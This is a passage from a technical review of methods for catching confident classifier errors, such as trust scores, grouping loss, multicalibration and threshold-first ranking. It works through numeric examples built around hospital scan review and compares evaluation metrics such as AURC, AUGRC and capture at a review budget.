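In a table, the unit of each column affects the trust score. If two patients differ by 30 years in age and by 1,000 in platelet count, the platelet count dominates the distance unless the columns are rescaled. Xiong and colleagues used the original columns for tabular data. If nobody had rescaled the card data beforehand, sums of money could have dominated the distance, which might help explain the trust score's poor results there. Another possible reason is that the same customer record can lead to either outcome, a kind of noise that the theorem leaves out.

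Corbière and colleagues attribute the trust score's problems with images to the number of dimensions. If the D coordinates of two random points are independent and follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distance between them is roughly 1/√(2D) of the average distance. That ratio is about 50% for two coordinates but only 3% for 512. With distances so similar, most trust scores would be close to 1.

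Real features are not independent, and the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues saw little difference when they computed trust scores from the logits (only ten for CIFAR-10) or from features reduced to 20 numbers. Another likely reason is that the network predicts the class from these same features. If it confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the cat's features probably lie among those of dogs, so the trust score is high too.

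Features from another source may help more. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) studies models that classify an image by matching it with written class names. Adding a measure of similarity between images improved error detection with each of three image encoders. DINOv2, a network trained separately from the classifier, worked best, improving AUROC by 4.78% on average over the strongest earlier method. The classifier had compared images only with text, so comparing them with other images added new information.

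*RAT* (2025) uses the distance from the input to the classifier's own decision boundary, rather than distances to training examples. This measures how much the input would have to change before the prediction changed, so it cannot show that a confident prediction conflicts with the training labels.

Class imbalance affects trust scores too. If n points are spread evenly over a region with D dimensions, the typical distance from a new scan in that region to the nearest point is proportional to n^(−1/D). Suppose 10,000 healthy scans and 100 tumour scans cover the same two-dimensional region. The nearest tumour scan is then typically ten times as far away as the nearest healthy one, so a "no cancer" prediction gets a trust score of around 10. That is reasonable if only 1% of the patients in this region have cancer, but every tumour the classifier misses there also gets a high score.

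Removing outliers can make trust scores worse at catching errors on rare diseases. With k = 10, the tenth neighbour of any point in a group of nine or fewer lies outside the group. If the training set has only nine examples of an unusual tumour and they lie far from the other tumours, the filter removes them first. A missed tumour of this type then has no close match left in the training set to lower its trust score.

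The filter helps protect against wrong labels. Suppose a classifier calls a tumour scan healthy. The closest training scan, at distance 0.1, also shows a tumour but is mislabelled "healthy", and the nearest correctly labelled tumour is at distance 0.4. The trust score is then 0.4/0.1 = 4, which wrongly suggests that the prediction is reliable. Removing the mislabelled scan would bring the score below 1, a warning, as long as the other healthy scans are more than 0.4 away. The filter is likely to remove a single mislabelled scan surrounded by tumours, but it may keep a group of ten or more with the same wrong label. Jiang and colleagues set α to 0 in their image experiments, which turned the filter off and left those scores unprotected against wrong labels.

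Xiong and colleagues use neighbours to look for wrong labels, flagging training examples whose label contradicts a prediction that the neighbours support. On a dataset of online questions labelled "sincere" or "insincere", they checked 500 labels by hand and estimated that 3% were wrong. They then list eight of the most suspicious questions, all labelled "insincere", and judge all eight to be sincere. These examples show that the method can find wrong labels, but they don't measure how many it misses.

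### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested eight alternatives to raw confidence, including trust scores and ConfidNet, and found that none consistently beat it. The six datasets covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina.

This is the most relevant independent test for the hospital because the classifiers had to find errors on ordinary scans rather than recognise images from unfamiliar classes. It does not rule out that a trust score helps on a particular task. The retina dataset has more than 42,000 test images, but the breast ultrasound dataset has only about 156, so a few errors there could change the order of the methods.

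*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue slides, reports that researchers have used trust scores to decide which model outputs to check. It warns that differences between scanners can distort the features, and that a trust score can be high when an artefact drives the prediction. For example, if most tumour slides in the training set had a pen mark on them, a healthy slide with a pen mark might lie close to them, and a wrong "tumour" prediction would get a high trust score.

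According to the review, trust scores take fairly little computation, because approximate searches can find neighbours quickly even in large datasets. Corbière and colleagues had called the computational demands a clear drawback. These demands are usually manageable when each example is a whole image, since a million scans with 512 features each take up about 2 gigabytes. They become a serious problem when every pixel counts as an example, as in CamVid.

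Bernhardt and colleagues, like the other studies above, ranked all errors, including low-confidence ones that radiologists would have reread anyway. A trust score could do worse on that measure and still find more of the errors with confidence above 0.90. Cenacchi and colleagues made that high-confidence comparison in *FALCON-Discover*.

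## What changes when high-confidence errors are concentrated?

Which detector works best on confident predictions depends on where the errors lie. They can bunch together in two ways.

Errors are concentrated in confidence when many of them fall in one part of the confidence scale, usually just above the threshold. In the plant classifier, the error rate was probably about 6% just above 0.95 and 0.3% further up. Reviewers can use raw confidence to find errors like these through threshold-first ranking, starting with the least confident prediction at or above the threshold and working upwards.

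Errors are concentrated in input space when they fall among similar inputs, such as scans from one machine or of one rare tumour. Predictions on those inputs may have the same confidence as thousands of correct predictions.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.95 and gets 50 of them wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, checking any 100 predictions finds about 5 errors. If 40 of the errors lie in one identifiable group of 100, checking that group finds 40. Calibration is perfect in both cases, because 95% of the predictions are right. Any function of confidence gives all 1,000 predictions the same value, so you can't tell the two cases apart using raw confidence or a calibrator applied to it.

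### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate this hidden variation in neural networks. Let q(x) be the true probability that the classifier is right about input x. For squared error, the grouping loss at confidence s is

GL(s) = variance of q(x) among inputs with confidence s

If the 50 errors are spread evenly, q is 0.95 for every input and the grouping loss is zero. If 40 of them lie in one group, q is 0.60 inside the group and 890/900, or 0.989, outside it:

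GL = 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.95)² + 0.9 × (0.989 − 0.95)² = 0.0136

The refinement error in the Brier score is the sum of the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew q(x) exactly. The table shows this split for the 1,000 predictions, with each confidence scored against whether the prediction was right.

| | Errors spread evenly | 40 errors in one group |
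|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0 | 0.0136 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.0475 | 0.0339 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The Brier scores are identical, so engineers who compare calibrators by Brier score would see no sign of the group.

Nobody can observe q(x) directly, because each input usually has only one recorded outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and use a decision tree to split each bin into regions of similar inputs, based on the network's internal features. Differences in accuracy between regions reveal part of the grouping loss, but the method does not detect variation within a region.

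Chance differences between regions would make a naive estimate too high. If the 1,000 predictions with evenly spread errors were split into 200 regions of five, the naive estimate would average about 0.0095, although the true value is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract this bias and measure accuracy on data not used to build the tree. They also subtract variation due to differences in confidence within a bin. Otherwise, errors concentrated at confidences just above 0.90 could look like a group in input space even though raw confidence already explains them.

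In a test of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. Isotonic regression corrected the average confidence but did not remove the grouping loss. One recalibrated network, ConvNeXt, was still strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifiers had little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but there was no evidence of it on five it had been trained on.

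The estimate is a lower bound, so the errors may be concentrated even when it is near zero. The tree may have failed to isolate the affected group, or the network's features may not distinguish it.

### When is recalibration enough?

A group matters to a decision only if knowing about it would change what someone does. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) work out how much a decision-maker loses by acting on imperfect probabilities. They divide this loss, which they call regret, into one part caused by miscalibration and another caused by grouping loss.

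Their formulas cover any decision between two options, including whether to accept a prediction or send it for review. Let K be the cost of an error in second readings, t = 1 − 1/K the confidence required by Chow's rule, and c the actual accuracy at a given confidence. Then, per prediction:

calibration regret = K × |c − t| if recalibration changes the decision, and 0 otherwise

Recalibration removes this part completely if the calibrator is accurate. The remaining regret depends on how q(x) varies around c, and the grouping loss puts limits on it:

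grouping regret ≥ K × max(0, GL − V)

grouping regret ≤ (K/2) × (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

Here V is (1 − c)(c − t) if c is at least t, and c(t − c) otherwise. It is the largest grouping loss possible without changing any decision. When c equals t, V is zero, so any grouping loss causes regret.

The table applies this to the 1,000 predictions with 40 errors in one group. It assumes that a second reading corrects any error.

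| Cost of an error | Required confidence | Lowest total cost using confidence alone | Lowest total cost knowing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 readings | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 readings | 0.95 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 200 readings | 0.995 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If an error costs only two readings, the hospital should accept every prediction, even in the group where 40% are wrong. If an error costs 200 readings, radiologists should reread everything. If it costs 20, accepting every prediction and rereading every one both cost 1,000 readings. But rereading only the group costs 100 readings and leaves 10 errors, which cost another 200, for a total of 300. The regret from not knowing the group is therefore 700 readings, which is within the formulas' range of 272 to 1,167.

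If a hospital can choose how many scans to reread, recalibration is enough when grouping loss is small or when the accuracy at each confidence is far from the required level. But if radiologists have time for exactly 100 checks, knowing the group helps no matter how harmful an error is, because they find 40 errors instead of about 5.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the theory on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of calibration regret closely predicted how much isotonic regression would help (r² = 0.88), while ECE was a poor predictor. Newer calibrators improved decisions less than isotonic regression did. Larger gains came from methods that also used the text, such as retraining the model's last layer. The estimated grouping regret predicted those extra gains moderately well (r² of about 0.5), while the usual measures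 of accuracy and calibration all had an r² of 0.1 or less.

### When does a trust score find the group?

A trust score can find a group of confident errors if the group lies closer to training examples of another class than to those of the predicted class. If the 100 suspicious scans are all "no cancer" predictions that lie near known tumours, most will have trust scores below 1, and radiologists who start with the lowest scores will reach them first.

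The trust score fails if the training data near the group support the wrong prediction. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which all the dogs in the training set are black and all the cats are white or brown. A classifier can separate these images perfectly by colour, so it confidently calls a white dog a cat.

Whether a trust score catches this mistake depends on how the features represent colour and shape. Suppose that a difference in colour adds a distance of a, and a difference in shape adds a distance of b. The white dog differs from the nearest dog only in colour and from the nearest cat only in shape, so

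trust score = distance to nearest dog / distance to nearest cat = a / b

A network that learned to classify by colour may produce internal features that give a = 5 and b = 1. The trust score is then 5, which wrongly supports "cat". Features from a different network might give a = 1 and b = 2, for a score of 0.5, which correctly casts doubt on "cat".

Sometimes the decisive feature is missing from the data. If a tumour is visible only from the side and the hospital stores only frontal scans, the patient's scan may look exactly like a healthy person's in any representation. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm can do better than blind search if the available features cannot characterise the errors.

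### Searching for blind spots

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a search for groups of confident errors that needs neither the classifier's training data nor access to its internal workings. It first divides the confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence. A person then checks one prediction from each group. The algorithm repeatedly picks the group to sample next, favouring groups where many checks have found errors and groups with few checks. It also adjusts its estimates as it uses up the predictions in a group.

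In the example, suppose the 1,000 predictions fall into ten groups of 100, one of which contains 40 errors. If reviewers check five predictions from each group, they use 50 checks and find about two errors in the bad group and perhaps one elsewhere. If they can identify the bad group from these results, they find about 20 more errors with another 50 checks there. The total is well below the 40 they would find if they knew the group in advance, but more than four times what they would find by checking at random.

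Lakkaraju and colleagues ran their experiments on film reviews, sentences labelled subjective or objective, product reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. They trained the product-review classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. For the other three datasets, they created blind spots by removing particular kinds of example from the training data. They counted a prediction as confident if its confidence was above 0.65, and limited the search to checking 20% of the confident predictions in one chosen class.

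Entropy measures how evenly the errors were spread across groups, and is lower when a few groups contain most of them. It was 32% to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. On the cat and dog images, the search performed better than checking images at random, starting with the least confident predictions, or starting with the images furthest from the training data. That last method did not use classes, so the result does not show how well a trust score would have performed.

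The experiments suggest that searching by group works when a blind spot exists. They don't show how common blind spots are, because most of those tested were created deliberately. The 0.65 threshold also includes many predictions that the hospital's radiologists would reread anyway.

### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Selective prediction can also harm a group of people or cases when confident errors are concentrated in it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which classifiers were known to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the condition in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to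 be undiagnosed and untreated.

Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the accepted predictions, both overall and in each group. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. In the group where the classifier had been least accurate to begin with, the results varied:

| Dataset | Accuracy in the worst group as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | Falls |
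| Waterbirds and landbirds | Mixed |
| Fluid around the lungs | Mixed |
| Toxic online comments | Mixed |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Rises slowly |

On the sentence task, answering only the most confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group. The gap between the two groups therefore widened from 12 percentage points to 20.

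Jones and colleagues tested whether abstention itself treated the groups unequally. They compared each real classifier with an artificial one that made the same total number of right and wrong predictions at each threshold but distributed them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the artificial ones on their worst groups. Averaging softmax outputs over dropout passes often improves the overall ranking of errors, but it gave similar results here.

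Whether abstaining improves accuracy on a group depends partly on how accurate the classifier is on that group before it abstains on anything. For two classes, Jones and colleagues define a margin whose size is ½ ln(confidence / (1 − confidence)) and whose sign is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. They prove that for many symmetric distributions of this margin, including the normal distribution, raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy on the remaining predictions if the initial accuracy is above 50% and reduces it if the initial accuracy is below 50%.

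Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.50 to 0.88 improves accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the mean is −0.5 instead, more confident predictions are more likely to be wrong. Raising the threshold then lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because it removes about 78% of the correct predictions but only 55% of the wrong ones.

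Retraining the classifier to minimise its loss on the worst group made accuracy more equal across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy in that group too. However, this retraining requires group labels for the training data, and somebody has to know in advance which groups matter.

### Correcting probabilities group by group

Multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups, addresses the problem without retraining the classifier. Perez-Lebel and colleagues' 2025 study includes a simple method of this kind called GLAR. It reuses the regions from their estimate of grouping loss and replaces each probability with the observed frequency among similar cases:

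new probability = share of positives among cases with the same output and in the same region

If "positive" means the prediction was right, the 100 predictions in the example's bad group get a new confidence of 0.60 and the other 900 get 0.989. Reviewers who start with the lowest values find all 40 of that group's errors in their first 100 checks. On the hate-speech data, GLAR improved decisions less than retraining the last layer or adding a second model, but it needed much less computation. Stacking boosted decision trees on top of the classifier took about ten million times as long as isotonic regression.

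These corrections require labelled examples from every region. If validation data contain 100 confident predictions from a group and 40 are wrong, the 95% margin of error on the group's error rate is about 10 percentage points. Collecting those 100 takes about 1,000 labelled confident predictions if the group makes up a tenth of them, and about 10,000 if it makes up a hundredth. With a single region, GLAR is histogram binning, and with too many regions, its frequencies come from too few cases to be reliable.

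Searching many small groups also turns up some with high error rates by chance. Suppose that 50 errors fall at random among 1,000 validation predictions, and an engineer divides these predictions into 50 groups of 20. There is about an even chance that at least one group contains four or more errors. The engineer would then see an error rate of at least 20%, four times the average, in a group that is no more prone to error than the others. Radiologists who gave that group priority would find no more errors than by checking at random. The engineer can guard against this by searching for groups in one half of the data and measuring their error rates in the other half, but that leaves fewer errors for each step.

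### Predicting the model's own loss

A failure predictor can find a bad group that no one has defined. It can substantially outperform the classifier's own probabilities only if multicalibration fails. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) proves the converse, that anyone who finds a failure of multicalibration can use it to build a loss predictor that improves on the classifier's own estimate of its loss.

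The 1,000 predictions show how this works. At confidence 0.95, the classifier's own estimate of its error rate is 0.05 for every input. A loss predictor that recognises the bad group would output 0.40 inside it and 0.011 outside. Let g(x) be the loss predictor's output. With an error counted as 1 and a right answer as 0, its improvement in squared error is

average of (error − 0.05)² − average of (error − g(x))² = 0.0475 − 0.0339 = 0.0136

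The improvement equals the grouping loss. The difference between the two estimates, g(x) − 0.05, also shows where the classifier's confidence is wrong. It is 0.35 in the bad group and about −0.04 elsewhere.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies the theorem to selective prediction and argues that a model's ability to forecast its own mistakes tightly controls its ranking error. The link is looser than that, because a loss predictor can also improve on the classifier's own estimate by correcting probabilities that are wrong everywhere. If 10% of the predictions at 0.95 were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, a loss predictor that always output 0.10 would beat the classifier's own estimate of 0.05, but it would not help reviewers choose which predictions to check.

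Gollakota and colleagues conclude that useful loss prediction is as hard as checking for multicalibration. In experiments, they also found that loss predictors did better on models with larger multicalibration errors. A failure predictor therefore still needs labelled errors from the bad group and, like ConfidNet on a small held-out set, may have too few to learn from.

### Recalibration aimed at confident errors

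*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) uses neighbours to decide which predictions deserve less confidence. For each input, the method finds the 20 most similar examples in a labelled reference set and takes the probability the classifier gave to each example's true class. These probabilities set a minimum for the new input, and any class whose probability reaches it counts as plausible. If the predicted class is the only plausible one, the method treats the prediction as probably right. Otherwise, it treats the prediction as suspect.

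For example, suppose a classifier assigns an image a probability of 0.97 for cat and 0.03 for dog. If it gave the true classes of some neighbours only 0.02, the minimum for a plausible class could be as low as 0.02, so both cat and dog would count as plausible. The prediction is then suspect despite its 0.97 confidence, because the classifier has made serious mistakes on similar images.

Ordinary isotonic regression recalibrates the predictions that are probably right. For suspect ones, a second isotonic regression learns to pull each probability towards an equal share for each of the C classes:

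target = βp + (1 − β) / C

With β = 0.9 and 100 classes, this lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.86. Because the target already rises with p, isotonic regression reproduces the formula and learns nothing from the correct labels. Suspect predictions also stay in the same order relative to each other, so any improvement in finding errors among them must come from separating them from the rest.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. Gharoun and colleagues divided 60,000 images into 55% for training and 15% each for the reference set, calibration and testing, so recalibration used 18,000 labelled images. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 with either 20 broad classes or 100 narrow ones, using two pretrained networks, BiT and CoAtNet. The method's ECE was worse than that of plain isotonic regression in all six combinations, which they expected because it deliberately lowers confidence.

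They then accepted every prediction whose entropy was below a fixed threshold and counted the errors among them. With BiT and 20 classes, the new method accepted far fewer errors than isotonic regression at the same threshold, but also far fewer predictions overall.

| Method | Entropy threshold | Predictions accepted | Accepted errors, as a share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.4 | 69.7% | 6.7% |
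| Neighbour-based method | 0.4 | 52.9% | 2.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3 | 55.5% | 3.2% |

Most of the apparent improvement disappears when isotonic regression uses a stricter threshold. Interpolating between its published results suggests that it would let through 2.6% to 2.9% at 52.9% coverage, only slightly more than the new method's 2.4%. The same estimate for the other five combinations shows no clear advantage for the new method, and with 100 classes, isotonic regression let through fewer errors with both networks.

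The neighbour test was also imprecise on the hardest task. With BiT and 100 classes, it marked 73% of the predictions as suspect, but 58% of those were correct. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, it marked 14.5% as suspect. Errors were more concentrated in that group, where about a third of the predictions were wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. But the group contained only 55% of all the errors, while reviewing the 17% of predictions with the highest entropy after isotonic regression would have found 70%.

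## How is the catching of high-confidence errors measured?

Gharoun and colleagues' method looked much better than isotonic regression by one measure and hardly better by another. The choice of measure matters at least as much for high-confidence errors, because the usual measures of selective prediction don't specifically assess how well a method catches them.

### Capture at a review budget

Suppose a detector sorts predictions from most to least suspicious, and people have time to check a fixed fraction of them, the review budget. They start at the top of the list and stop when the budget runs out. Then

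capture = high-confidence errors among the predictions checked / all high-confidence errors

Cenacchi and colleagues use checking budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of all test predictions. Random checking with a 20% budget captures 20% of the errors on average. To measure how much that figure varies by chance, they simulated 10,000 random reviews. On a dataset with about 270 high-confidence errors per run, 95% of these reviews captured between 15% and 25% of the errors.

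To see how many high-confidence errors a detector can catch using raw confidence alone, suppose a classifier makes 10,000 calibrated predictions, and an error counts as high-confidence if the classifier's confidence was 0.90 or above.

| Raw confidence | Predictions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 3,000 | 750 | 25% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
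| Above 0.99 | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |

The classifier makes 975 errors, of which 225 are high-confidence. Reviewers can check 2,000 predictions, and the result depends on where they start.

| Review order | High-confidence errors found | Capture | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | 0 | 0% | at least 500 |
| Most confident first | about 10 | 4% | about 10 |
| Random | 45 | 20% | 195 |
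| Threshold-first | 150 | 67% | 150 |

Reviewers who start with the least confident predictions use all 2,000 checks on predictions below 0.90, where no error counts as high-confidence. Those who start with the most confident predictions check the ones that are most often right. Threshold-first ranking starts at 0.90 and works upwards, so the 2,000 checks cover the whole band from 0.90 to 0.95 and find all 150 errors in it.

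Part of this gain comes from skipping predictions below the confidence threshold, which can't be high-confidence errors. If reviewers picked 2,000 at random from the 7,000 predictions above the threshold, they would find about 64 high-confidence errors instead of 45. The rest of the gain comes from reviewing the least confident of those 7,000 first. In a calibrated model, a prediction with confidence s has a 1 − s chance of being wrong, so the ones just above the threshold are the most likely of the 7,000 to be errors. No other order based on confidence alone finds more high-confidence errors on average.

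Threshold-first ranking therefore captures two thirds of the errors without using the input or the training data. This works even if the errors within each band are spread evenly over every kind of scan.

Threshold-first ranking finds 150 of the 975 errors, while checking the least confident predictions first finds at least 500. If nobody has checked anything yet and all errors do equal harm, reviewers should start with the least confident predictions. Threshold-first ranking suits the hospital because its radiologists already reread every scan with confidence below 0.90. If they had only 2,000 checks in total, threshold-first ranking would be better only if a high-confidence error did more than 500/150, or about 3.3, times as much harm as a low-confidence one.

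### AUROC for high-confidence errors

Capture describes performance at one budget, while the AUROC that Cenacchi and colleagues also report covers all budgets. This AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-confidence error ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen prediction of any other kind. The other predictions include low-confidence errors, so ranking one of these above a high-confidence error lowers the AUROC as much as ranking a correct prediction above it.

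In the example, if the order within each band is random, checking the least confident predictions first has an AUROC of 0.52 for high-confidence errors, and threshold-first ranking has 0.82. Both methods rank the 7,000 confident predictions in the same way, with an AUROC of 0.75 among those alone. The only difference is that checking the least confident first puts the 3,000 doubtful predictions at the top of the list, while threshold-first ranking puts them at the bottom.

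This matters when comparing a new detector with raw confidence. A trust score with an AUROC of 0.80 would seem far better than confidence if the baseline were 0.52, but threshold-first ranking would beat it. A ranking can also have an AUROC slightly above chance and still catch no errors within the review budget. Least-confident-first review has an AUROC of 0.52 but catches none with 2,000 checks, while random review catches 20%.

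### What risk-coverage measures reward

Most studies of selective prediction report AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected risk when the coverage is picked uniformly at random. A hospital that has already chosen its threshold needs to know the selective risk at that threshold, which AURC doesn't give.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, introduced the excess AURC, which subtracts the area that a perfect ordering would have. For a classifier with error rate r, that area is approximately

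perfect AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

A CIFAR-100 network with an error rate of 0.29 would have an AURC of 0.048 if every correct prediction were ranked above every error. For the 10,000 predictions, which have an error rate of 0.0975, the same ranking would give an AURC of 0.005.

AURC gives the most weight to the most confident errors. Let u be the share of predictions that rank at least as high as a given error. The error then counts among the answers at every coverage c from u to 1. At each of these coverages it adds 1/(cn) to the selective risk, because the system answers cn cases. Averaging over all coverages gives the error's total contribution:

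contribution to AURC = −ln(u) / n

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derive this weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* and show that it averages 1 over all positions. AURC is therefore the ordinary error rate, reweighted so that errors near the top of the ranking count more and those near the bottom count less.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. They replace selective risk with the generalized risk, which divides by all cases instead of only the answered ones:

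generalized risk = wrong answers given / all cases

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average generalized risk over all coverages. An error now adds 1/n to the generalized risk at every coverage from u to 1, so it contributes (1 − u)/n to the AUGRC. The table leaves out the common factor 1/n.

| Position of the error in the ranking | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
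|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% of the way down | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AUGRC depends only on the classifier's accuracy a and its AUROC for all errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or a wrong one ranks above a correct one. (Traub and colleagues omit the "half" in their description.) Higher accuracy or AUROC always improves AUGRC, and Traub and colleagues object that AURC lacks this property. Two invented classifiers with 20 predictions each show the difference.

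| | Errors at positions (1 = most confident) | Accuracy | AUROC for all errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1, 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.050 |
| Second classifier | 9, 10, 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.079 |

A lower value is better for both areas. The first classifier makes fewer errors and has the higher AUROC, but the second has the lower AURC because the first classifier's most confident prediction is wrong.

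Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers, using its abstention output as the confidence score, had better accuracy and AUROC than dropout with an entropy score, but worse AURC. A few very confident errors among its 446 caused the worse AURC. The images in those cases were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the test labels.

Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six datasets that Jaeger and colleagues had used. The broader finding still held, as no score consistently beat raw confidence. The dropout average had beaten raw confidence on all six datasets by AURC. By AUGRC, it did so on five and did slightly worse on object groups (6.89 against 6.86, both multiplied by 1,000).

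The extra weight AURC puts on confident errors is a flaw for someone who minds every undetected error equally. A hospital that fears confident errors more might want some extra weight on them, but AURC sets that weight by the error's position in the ranking, regardless of how much harm the error does. Neither area measures what reviewers looking for high-confidence errors would find. The next table applies all three measures to the four review orders for the 10,000 predictions, treating the predictions checked last as the most trusted.

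| Review order | Capture | AUROC for high-confidence errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | 0% | 0.52 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Random | 20% | 0.50 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| Threshold-first | 67% | 0.82 | 0.170 | 0.068 |
| Most confident first | 4% | 0.48 | 0.183 | 0.075 |

The order that captures no high-confidence errors scores best on both areas, while the order that captures the most scores worse than random. Both areas are better when the safest cases are answered first, and threshold-first ranking is no use for this because it leaves the 3,000 doubtful predictions unchecked until the end.

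Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the coverage range when the rest is irrelevant to an application. Another remedy is to compute the measure on the confident predictions alone. Geifman and colleagues did something similar while training a network on CIFAR-100, measuring excess AURC separately for the 5,000 most confident and the 5,000 least confident of 10,000 images. The ranking of the least confident images kept improving until training ended. The ranking of the most confident images was best around the 130th pass through the training data and among its worst at the end, which a single figure for all 10,000 images would not have shown.

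### Errors that confidence already predicts

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) is a close precedent for threshold-first ranking. It compared ways of finding wrong predictions with confidence above 0.65, using the same kinds of text and image data as Lakkaraju and colleagues. One method, by Bansal and Weld, rewarded errors found near many confident predictions, to spread the search across different kinds of input. A simpler method checked the most uncertain predictions first. With 100 checks among 1,000 predictions, the simpler method found more errors and also scored higher on the measure that Bansal and Weld's method was meant to maximize.

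Maurer and Bennette took this as a reason to change the measure. If 5% of predictions at 0.95 are wrong, as the confidence implies, then finding those errors reveals no new weakness in the model. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that the stated confidence predicts:

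standardized discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence), summed over the predictions checked

In the example, the 2,000 predictions checked under threshold-first ranking have an average confidence of 0.925, so the expected number of errors is 2,000 × 0.075 = 150. The checks find 150, so the ratio of found to expected errors is 1. Any order based on calibrated confidence alone has a ratio of about 1. Suppose 2,000 checks ordered by a trust score also find 150 errors, but the checked predictions have an average confidence of 0.97. The expected number is then 60 and the ratio is 2.5, so the trust score must contain information that the confidence lacks.

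The ratio is a good test of whether a detector has found regions of the input space where errors are concentrated, provided the model is calibrated. If the model is overconfident everywhere, even checking inputs at random gives a ratio above 1, so Bennette and colleagues first applied temperature scaling to all their classifiers.

The ratio is a poor guide to how useful a detector is. The two detectors in the example save the hospital from the same number of errors, although their ratios differ. A detector could also get a ratio of 100 by checking ten predictions with a confidence of 0.999 and finding one error, although its capture would be under half a percent. A test that reports both measures can show how many errors a detector finds and how many of those confidence alone would have pointed to.

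### Making the comparison fair

Every comparison of detectors for high-confidence errors should include threshold-first ranking. The simplest way to do this is to have every detector rank the same predictions, those with confidence at or above the threshold, and compare only the rankings. Otherwise, a score that uses input features gets credit for avoiding low-confidence predictions, which doesn't require any information about the input.

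The high-confidence pool has to be selected using one stated confidence score, normally the raw one, so that recalibration can't move errors out of it. A calibrator may still reorder the predictions within the pool, and how many errors it catches then shows whether the new order helps.

The capture rate also depends on how many predictions are above the threshold. If only 1,500 of the 10,000 were, a budget of 2,000 would cover them all, and threshold-first ranking would capture 100% of the high-confidence errors however it ordered them. A budget set as a share of all predictions can therefore make the task trivial on one dataset and hard on another.

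Capture also does not show how many checks it takes to find each error. Threshold-first ranking finds 150 errors in 2,000 checks, or one in 13. If a more accurate classifier made only 15 high-confidence errors, the same 67% capture would mean finding ten errors in 2,000 checks, or one in 200. A hospital might pay for the first review but not the second, so an evaluation should report both capture and the number of errors found per case reviewed.

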